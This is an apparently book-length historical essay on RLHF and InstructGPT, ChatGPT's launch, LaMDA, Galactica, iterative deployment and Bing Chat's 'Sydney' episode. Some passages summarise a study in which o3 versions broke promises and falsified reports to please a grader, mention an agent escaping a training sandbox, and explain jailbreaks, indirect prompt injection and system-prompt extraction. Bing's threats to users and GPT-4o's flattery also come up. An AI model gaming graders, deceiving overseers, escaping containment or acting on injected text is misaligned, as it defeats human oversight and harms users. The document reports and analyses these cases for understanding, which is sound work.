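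OpenAI also told the labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to reverse that order for the final evaluation. The customers whose prompts OpenAI used mostly came from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards people in the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to these particular people, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

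### What improved

In the main test, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. The table compares the two models at 175 billion parameters each.

| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Contractors' preference | Preferred 85% of the time |
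| The same, with a few-shot prompt for GPT-3 | Preferred 71% of the time |
| Toxic text after a request to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without such a request | About the same |
| Toxic text after a request to be toxic | Much more |
| Stereotypes in paired sentences | No improvement |

The preference result is fairly robust. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the few-shot prompt that helped GPT-3 most, so the comparison used a carefully prompted GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But all the judges were paid contractors, who had to guess what the customers wanted.

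InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness varied by test. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, the InstructGPT models added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues first reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the conference version, they wrote only "more often", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

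Bias hardly changed from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. DisinfoLab, a student-led group at the College of William & Mary, ran its own test and found about 12% fewer biased completions with InstructGPT. According to Diplomatic Courier's *OpenAI's fix for GPT-3 proves problematic*, biased completions became less common for race and religion but more common for gender and sexuality.

On other benchmarks, mixing in the original training text removed most of the alignment tax. InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a description, but still scored lower on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

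Some of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes came from its training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favor this kind of hedging because they had told contractors to reward humility.

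A model that follows instructions also follows harmful ones, as the result for toxic requests shows. OpenAI conceded that InstructGPT might be easier to misuse than GPT-3, and said that training a model to refuse reliably was an open problem. The first product of its alignment research therefore reduced the risk of a model doing something its user did not intend, but may have increased the risk from users with bad intentions.

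### From abstract agents to a product

Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues had introduced this form of RLHF in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that he had considered using artificial feedback for that project, but Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. A first attempt with language models the same year looked unpromising. OpenAI tried again with better models and published results in 2019, followed by a system that learned to summarize text from human comparisons.

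Christiano never regarded RLHF as a full solution. He thought any simple plan for alignment would involve people judging a model's actions, and would fail once the consequences of those actions became too hard to judge. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to considered human judgments too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in how such training would fail. He wanted to get the basic method working so that others would study its failures.

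Ouyang and colleagues described earlier alignment research as "rather abstract". Much of it was theory, such as how to design an agent that would not resist correction, or experiments in tiny artificial worlds. Language models already produced bad outputs for paying customers, and researchers could see within weeks whether a fix worked. In 2021, Amanda Askell, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, and colleagues at Anthropic similarly proposed language assistants as a testbed for alignment research. They defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI adopted the definition, and Anthropic trained its own assistant with RLHF in 2022.

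Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that work on current models does not directly address problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people. A contractor who can see that a summary is wrong may not be able to find the flaw in a plan that no human could have written.

InstructGPT also gave companies a commercial reason to fund alignment research. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API on January 27, 2022, after more than a year of trials, and called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that time more cost-effective than training larger models. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with nearly the same method. People worried about AI risk then had to consider whether they had helped make AI safer or had only helped companies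 sell it.

### Did RLHF make the world safer?

Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He argued that researchers can hardly study the harder problems of alignment before they have put the simple solutions into practice, and that few people will believe in a failure of RLHF that nobody has observed. He also argued that more ambitious proposals need the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and the developer still has to train them on the judge's verdicts.

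Critics mainly objected that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF had had little effect on revenue so far, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once they needed it. He argued that holding it back would only have hidden how capable the models were, and that progress would have been more abrupt when people found out.

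One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which they thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. They compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI research. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to training on conversation, a release that made it much easier to use, and a better underlying model.

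Comparing two of OpenAI's models partly tests the claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, using a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better, though another participant pointed out that the two might also differ in their pretraining data. The InstructGPT experiment is a cleaner comparison because both models started from the same GPT-3. In that experiment, contractors 73% of the time preferred the full-size model with RLHF to the one that only imitated demonstrations. This result counts against the claim, but it doesn't show how many people would have used a ChatGPT built without RLHF.

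The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggests. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Neither could derive such a figure from data. The critic was more worried that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other, which would make regulation harder. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had closed a gap between what models could do and what the public believed, and that another product would soon have done the same.

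Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had sped up dangerous technology. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen earlier, and that any harm from the speed-up has to be weighed against the benefit of studying alignment problems earlier. His reply refutes this argument, but whether the speed-up did more good than harm still depends on what researchers did with the extra time.

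A different objection was that RLHF hides problems. People reward answers that look good, so training removes the visible faults and may leave the others. Christiano accepted that some behavior looks fine but is bad, but argued that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use weak judges, and study the results. By 2026 researchers had begun to measure the problem.

### Pleasing the grader

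A model trained on scores can learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

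They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behavior to copy.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

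| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was about as honest as it believed the grader wanted. In one transcript that the researchers selected, it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and used the tool. It showed the same pattern when the task was to falsify reports to a regulator.

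Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even invented European laws. Training made little difference when two of these other parties conflicted, so the later models had not simply become better at absorbing the documents.

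The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways they did not check. Grading in such runs is largely automatic, for example by running tests on a program, so the study does not measure the effect of human ratings. But RLHF also trains the language model on scores from another program, and the people whose ratings are used to train that program have weaknesses too. These led to mild problems in InstructGPT, which hedged, and more serious ones in a later model, GPT-4o, which flattered users.

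More training may not remove the problem. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such a model, when trained on honesty, may learn only that honesty is being graded in that setting. They cite preliminary support from their own earlier study, in which alignment training generalized significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

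## ChatGPT and the chatbots held back before it

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. Several other companies already had language models that could hold a conversation or write at length. Google kept its chatbot, LaMDA, almost entirely inside the company. Anthropic used an early version of its assistant, Claude, for safety research. Meta put a science model called Galactica online that November and took it down two days later.

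### LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of Google models built for dialogue. The largest had 137 billion parameters, somewhat fewer than GPT-3, and its training text included more than a billion conversations. The paper's many authors included Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson, the three researchers whose names are missing from the published version of "Stochastic Parrots".

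For each reply, LaMDA first generated several candidates. A classifier trained on the judgments of paid crowdworkers removed those it rated unsafe. The model could then check claims with a search system, a translator or a calculator. Finally, it ranked the remaining candidates and showed the user the highest-ranked one.

Google rated the replies on whether they were sensible, specific and interesting. It needed all of these because a program can score well on sense alone by being dull. One that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness. Google also measured what it called groundedness:

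groundedness = replies whose factual claims reliable sources support / all replies that make factual claims

Larger models wrote better conversation, but increasing their size improved safety and groundedness much less. Fine-tuning improved both, though the models still scored below the crowdworkers. Google therefore had measurements to support its caution. They showed that the models made plausible but false statements, the same weakness users soon found in ChatGPT.

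In August 2022 Google began letting some people try LaMDA through an app with a waiting list. The app offered a few narrow demonstrations, including one in which the chatbot would talk only about dogs.

### An engineer's claim that LaMDA was sentient

By then LaMDA was famous because Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had claimed that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. Lemoine came to believe this while testing it for discriminatory language. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* and published a transcript in which LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being switched off. Google, which had already put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, said its reviewers had found no evidence for the claim. It dismissed him in July.

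The transcript is weak evidence for or against LaMDA's sentience. Lemoine and a collaborator put it together from several sessions and edited their own questions. Early on, they told LaMDA they assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly will tend to agree, and it can draw on plenty of fiction about thinking machines. It could write the same sentences whether or not it felt anything.

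*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether a language model can be conscious, points out that LaMDA's architecture is similar to that of the GPT models. Anyone who accepted Lemoine's argument would therefore have had to consider seriously whether GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling access to, was sentient too. Few people drew that conclusion. Bender and colleagues had warned a year earlier that readers would imagine a mind behind fluent text, and Lemoine was a striking example because his job was to test the system. But their warning is about how people read text, and it would apply even if the machine did have experiences.

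### Galactica

On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference texts. Meta advertised it as a tool that could summarize research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon had it write an article on the history of bears in space. It also made up papers and attributed them to real scientists. Meta closed the public demonstration on November 17 but left the model weights available for download, so anyone able to run the model could still use it.

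ChatGPT, released 13 days later, also invented papers, yet OpenAI kept it online. One reason is probably that the companies had promised different things. Scientists judged Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, and by that standard made-up references were disqualifying. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for general conversation and published a list of its faults. ChatGPT also refused more requests. A VentureBeat reporter who had been dismayed by antisemitic text from Galactica asked ChatGPT whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and was relieved to find that it had safeguards.

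### Who could have released a chatbot first?

Google had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it had commercial reasons for not releasing LaMDA. In December 2022 Jeff Dean told Google's staff that a company of its size faced more "reputational risk" than a startup and had to move more cautiously, CNBC reported. People ask Google for facts, and a chatbot that made them up could damage its main business. Outsiders could not test LaMDA freely, so nobody can say how it would have compared with ChatGPT in public use.

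Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who helped develop LaMDA, had left Google by the time the LaMDA paper appeared. Their new company, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Meanwhile, Microsoft was testing a chatbot on users of its search engine in India.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company holding back a chatbot for safety reasons. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It started offering Claude to customers in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The decision delayed Claude by about a year but could not delay chatbots in general, because their arrival depended on whichever company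 was most willing to release one.

### What was new about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. OpenAI used RLHF to fine-tune it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Developers could already use related models through the API, which had dropped its waiting list a year earlier. An essay in Communications of the ACM argued that ChatGPT was not much more intelligent or powerful than earlier versions of GPT-3 and made the same kinds of mistakes.

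OpenAI added dialogue to the training. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it had rewritten as dialogues. To train the reward model, it took messages from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank the results.

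Dialogue made the model easier to correct. A user could say that an answer had missed the point, and the next answer would reflect the complaint, because the program sends the earlier messages along with the new one and the whole conversation serves as the prompt. Users no longer had to know how to write a few-shot prompt, since they could find a good request by trial and error.

OpenAI illustrated another difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened, writing that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then described what he might have thought of the modern country.

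ChatGPT was also new in how easily people could access it. Anyone in a supported country could create an account on a website and use it for free, without going through a programming interface.

### The faults OpenAI listed

OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", a fault now usually called hallucination, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix.

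ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The reward model had learned which answers trainers preferred, and a trainer who did not check a claim might prefer a confident error. Training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

The remaining reason is that the right demonstration depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which the trainer cannot see. Suppose a trainer who knows the history of a small town writes a good answer about it, but the relevant facts were not in the model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning on that answer teaches the model to write confidently about things it has not learned. If the trainer instead writes "I don't know" about something the model has learned, the model learns to withhold information it has.

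OpenAI listed other faults. ChatGPT might say it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the user slightly reworded the question. It was wordy, because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked for clarification. It also sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI expected its content filter to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text.

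### A launch with low expectations

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that people who tested it before launch were unenthusiastic because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build chatbots for particular professions, but lacked suitable training data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the public release as close to a last resort and admitted he had doubted it would work. Altman said he had expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". OpenAI repeated in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) that the speed of adoption had shocked it.

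A company has reasons to describe a success as accidental, since that sounds better than a calculated one. OpenAI was selling shares to investors at the time, and Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the sale to the launch date. OpenAI said the timing was coincidental. But its executives' accounts agree with each other, and later testimony in a lawsuit gave them some support.

Helen Toner, who had been on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). The jury watched her recorded deposition on May 6, 2026, in Oakland, California, during the trial of Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto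 and Field (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company.

Another former board member, Shivon Zilis, testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. Both witnesses had a connection to the dispute. Toner had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and OpenAI reversed the decision within days. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Still, they agreed that nobody had told the board beforehand.

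On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, DW reported. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

There is an innocent explanation for the board's ignorance. OpenAI's managers may have seen ChatGPT as a free preview of technology already on sale, and so not thought it needed the board's attention. Even so, the arrangement was weak because the board could only oversee decisions that the managers recognized as important, and by Altman's own account they had misjudged this one by a factor of ten.

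### From a million users to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days. Later figures come mostly from OpenAI and do not all measure the same thing. The billion users announced in July 2026 covered all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex, according to CP24's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective" figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. The true number of people may be lower, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. OpenAI described a method in 2025 that counted visitors without an account by their browser cookies, so one person with a phone and a laptop could count twice.

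| Date | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | More than 1 million in total | Kahn |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | Altman, at an OpenAI conference |
| End of July 2025 | More than 700 million a week | Radar Digital |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million a week | CP24 |
| End of July 2026 | More than 1 billion, all products | CP24 |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI |

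An outside estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower supports the general scale. It put the ChatGPT app's monthly users at one billion in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users were a different person, they would make up about one in seven people on Earth.

### What people use it for

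The most detailed study of ChatGPT's use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities. They sampled about a million conversations from consumer accounts and had language models sort the messages into categories, so that no researcher read them. By July 2025 users were sending around 18 billion messages a week.

Nearly 80% of the conversations were about getting practical guidance, seeking information, or writing. Writing was the most common use at work, and users often asked ChatGPT to improve their own text. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, although programmers had been among the most enthusiastic early users.

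In 2019 OpenAI had worried mainly about propaganda, spam and impersonation, but Chatterji and colleagues found that most people wanted ChatGPT's help with ordinary tasks. Misuse could still have been common in absolute terms, because even a small share of 18 billion messages a week is a very large number. Relationships and personal reflection, a use that is harmless in most cases, made up 1.9% of messages by their estimate, or more than 340 million a week.

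The sample leaves out business accounts, users under 18, and people who had asked OpenAI not to train on their conversations. Most of the authors worked for OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because only OpenAI has the messages.

### What users found in the first weeks

Kahn reported that within a day of the launch, people had used ChatGPT to fix code, write a cookie recipe and draft a script for the sitcom *Seinfeld*. A dermatologist asked it medical questions, and students had it do their homework. AI specialists looked for its limits and published their findings in what *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* called "an avalanche of tweets".

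Hallucinations caused the first institutional response. On December 5, 2022, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its moderators explained that too many of the answers were wrong, that they usually looked right, and that they were very easy to produce. Users had posted thousands of them, and the volunteers who checked answers could not keep up, because checking an answer took an expert much longer than generating one. Nobody had set out to harm the site, and many users who posted the answers probably thought they were helping.

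Schools reacted within weeks as well. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school network in December, and New York City followed in January 2023. Cheating with ChatGPT surprised most teachers but not OpenAI, where Brown and colleagues had listed fraudulent student essays among the likely misuses of GPT-3. The blocks had little effect on homework, since students could use ChatGPT on their own phones, and New York lifted its ban in May.

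In January 2023, OpenAI released a tool for detecting machine-written text. By the company's own figures, it recognized 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. In a class of 100 essays, 20 of them by ChatGPT, it would on average catch about 5 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 7 of the other 80. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July because it was too inaccurate.

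Other users tried to get around the model's refusals with prompts that became known as jailbreaks. In ChatGPT's first days, Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* mentioned that people could manipulate it into giving dangerous responses. Many jailbreaks presented the forbidden request as fiction, for instance by asking the model to play a character who ignored its rules. OpenAI changed the model in response, and users came up with new jailbreaks.

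*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gives two explanations for why some prompts get past a model's refusal training. The first is that training has several goals, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set them against each other. The second is that refusal training covers a narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

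An experiment by the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi fits the second explanation. In December 2022 he asked ChatGPT for a program that would judge from a person's race and gender whether they would make a good scientist. The program approved only white men. ChatGPT often declined to state such opinions in plain English, but it evidently had not learned to recognize them in code. Altman replied on Twitter by asking Piantadosi to click the thumbs-down button so that OpenAI could improve the model.

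### The case for iterative deployment

Altman's reply was an example of OpenAI's general policy. The launch announcement described ChatGPT as "the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". OpenAI asked users to report bad answers, especially harmful ones that might come up in ordinary use, and offered a prize of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback.

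Altman explained the policy more fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), arguing that a gradual transition gives people, institutions and governments time to understand AI, experience its effects and write rules for it. Teachers, for example, began rethinking homework in December 2022 because their students had a chatbot. A report on the future abilities of language models probably would not have had the same effect. Because teachers started while the chatbot was still unreliable, they had a few years to adapt before much stronger ones arrived.

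Supporters also argue that a laboratory cannot find every flaw alone. The history of ChatGPT supports this, since its early testers could not say what it was for and a million users found out in less than a week. OpenAI had learned something similar from GPT-3, which customers misused in ways the company had not expected. OpenAI could then fix some of the problems users reported.

Finally, small steps should be safer than large ones. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its worst failures should be only slightly worse, and developers can correct them before the next step. A laboratory that developed AI in secret for ten years and then released it would give the world no chance to correct failures along the way.

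ChatGPT fits this last argument only in part. Its underlying model was a modest advance on what OpenAI already sold, but the number of people using OpenAI's models jumped within days. This jump in use is what overwhelmed Stack Overflow's moderators. The text generators of the previous year could have written similar wrong answers, but far fewer people used them. A company that measures its steps only by the capability of its models will miss this kind of increase in use.

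### The case against

Kahn mentions critics who considered the release itself dangerous and a sign of how far OpenAI had moved from its original approach. One objection to iterative deployment is that it makes the public into test subjects. ChatGPT's users chose to open an account, and OpenAI had told them about the chatbot's faults, but the moderators and teachers who dealt with the results hadn't agreed to any of it. A drug company must show that a drug is reasonably safe before selling it, and it tests the drug on consenting volunteers. Defenders can argue that society handles most software differently and that a wrong answer about code does little damage. This defense is weaker when people ask a chatbot about their health or rely on it in a crisis.

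The second objection is that releases put pressure on competitors. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because it feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, OpenAI was already under competitive pressure, and releasing ChatGPT added to that pressure.

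Competition undermines the case for gradual release, which assumes that a company will pause long enough to learn from each step. A developer whose rivals are about to release something has less time to study user reports and more reason to accept known faults. Withholding a model also becomes less useful, as Anthropic's experience with Claude suggests. Yet the same pressure favors early release if one believes that somebody will do it anyway and that a more careful company should have some influence over what users come to expect. The dispute therefore depends largely on how long other companies would have waited if OpenAI had not gone first, which nobody can say with confidence.

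Another objection is that experience with weak systems may teach little about strong ones. Users could read ChatGPT's mistakes on the screen and press a button to report them. OpenAI could then retrain the model, and the harm done in the meantime was usually limited. A more capable system that acts on its own could do serious damage before anyone reads its output, or could behave well only while it expects to be observed. Højmark and colleagues provide evidence for the second concern, having found that versions of o3 adjusted their honesty to what they believed the grader wanted.

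OpenAI has partly accepted the distinction. In its recommendations on AI progress, OpenAI described one school of thought in which AI develops like earlier technologies and society has a chance to adapt. It said this view fit AI at about the present level, and contrasted such AI with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### Altman's call for limits

On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Altman wrote that AI had come a long way from the "bumbling preview" of 2022. According to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before. The same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

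The essay proposes that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. It adds that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman want the rules to apply to all the leading laboratories so that cautious ones do not fall behind. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that an AI agent had broken out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI then suspended work on its strongest models in September. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

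That incident took place during training. Iterative deployment offers no protection against a model that causes trouble before its release.

The rules OpenAI now proposes would also require a laboratory to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, which is close to what Brundage had asked for in the argument over GPT-2. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then asked its users what was wrong with it.

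OpenAI favors defining the thresholds by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number that tends to fall as models become more capable. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into tokens, so laboratories would need a common unit and a text that none of them had trained on. It also does not measure whether a model obeys its developers. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

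Constantin notes that the essay leaves the main practical questions open: where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, and what would happen to one that did not.

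## Bing Chat and the "Sydney" conversations

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. ChatGPT could draw only on its training and what the user typed, while Bing Chat could also search the web. In its first days, Bing Chat argued with users about what year it was, called a student a threat, and told a journalist that it loved him. Ten days after the announcement, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

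### How a language model uses a search engine

If someone asks which museums in Lisbon are open on Mondays, the language model first writes a search query, such as "Lisbon museums open Monday". The search engine returns matching pages, and a program copies extracts from them into the model's prompt, alongside the company's instructions and the conversation so far. The model continues this text with an answer and marks the source extract for each statement. The program then turns the marks into links. Researchers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

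Searching does not change the model's parameters. As with few-shot prompting, anything new has to be in the prompt, so the probability of an answer depends on three kinds of text:

p(answer | company's instructions, conversation, retrieved pages)

Retrieval lets a model answer questions about events after its training, and the links let readers check what it wrote. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that users liked the citations and that 71% had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up. Bing had more trouble with live sports scores and figures from financial reports. In the launch demonstration, it had gotten some numbers wrong when summarizing a quarterly report from the clothing company Gap, errors that the engineer Dmitri Brereton noticed a few days later. Microsoft planned to give the model four times as much retrieved text for such questions.

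Giving the model more text helps if the extracts left out the right number, but not if the model copies the number wrongly. A correct citation can also point to an unreliable page. In March 2023 Bing falsely told users that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. It cited a news article about Bard making the same claim, which Bard had based on a joke in an online forum.

### Instructions in other people's text

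In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues treated the model's ability to take its task from the text as a strength. This ability becomes a weakness when strangers write some of the text. The model receives the company's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence on a web page can look just like an instruction.

The programmer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in September 2022, as he recalls in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024). The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent that attack because a database accepts commands and data separately. A language model doesn't separate them. Its developer can train it to give more weight to some parts of the prompt, but training only makes the wrong response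 less likely.

At first the attackers were users, who mostly affected their own conversations. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker and the user can be different people. In what they called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or an email, and the model receives them when it retrieves the text for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the chatbot and little technical skill.

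Greshake and colleagues tried this on Bing Chat and on programs they had built themselves with GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3.5. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page in Microsoft's browser, text on that page could change how the chatbot behaved, even if the user could not see the text. A manipulated chatbot could persuade its user to reveal personal details, recommend a fraudulent website or misreport what a document said. People who have learned to distrust suspicious emails might still trust their search engine. An assistant that reads and sends email could pass the instructions on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

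These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but they were selected examples and do not show how often an attack would succeed against ordinary users. Greshake and colleagues also noted that retrieved text could accidentally make a chatbot hostile. The technology site Ars Technica had reported on a prompt injection against Bing Chat, and when users had Bing read the article, it denied the story and became hostile toward them.

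### From India to the front page

Microsoft had been testing a search chatbot code-named Sydney for more than two years. According to a company spokesperson quoted in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), the tests began in India in late 2020 with "earlier models".

On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney answered that nobody would listen and added: "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." It called a plan to share screenshots "futile and desperate". Mollman (2023) reports these replies in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* but could not independently confirm that they were authentic. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot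 "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply in which the chatbot rejects Gupta's feedback. Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot completely or remove it. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the thread was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of testers on February 7, and within days millions of people were on the waiting list. Silicon Republic reported that Microsoft described Bing's language model as more powerful than ChatGPT and "customised specifically for search". The site also described screenshots in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022 to a user who had asked when a film was showing.

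Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, was among the people who got Bing to reveal its instructions, which included a rule against disclosing the name Sydney. He posted the rules on Twitter. A model can make up instructions when asked for them, but Microsoft told The Verge that the published rules were genuine. Von Hagen later asked Bing for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web, found his posts, and called him a potential threat to its integrity and safety. It also wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison used as a headline on February 15.

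This exchange was possible because Bing could search the web. Without search, a chatbot would have had no record of what von Hagen had posted a few days earlier. Search also let Bing find and respond to any article about its own behavior.

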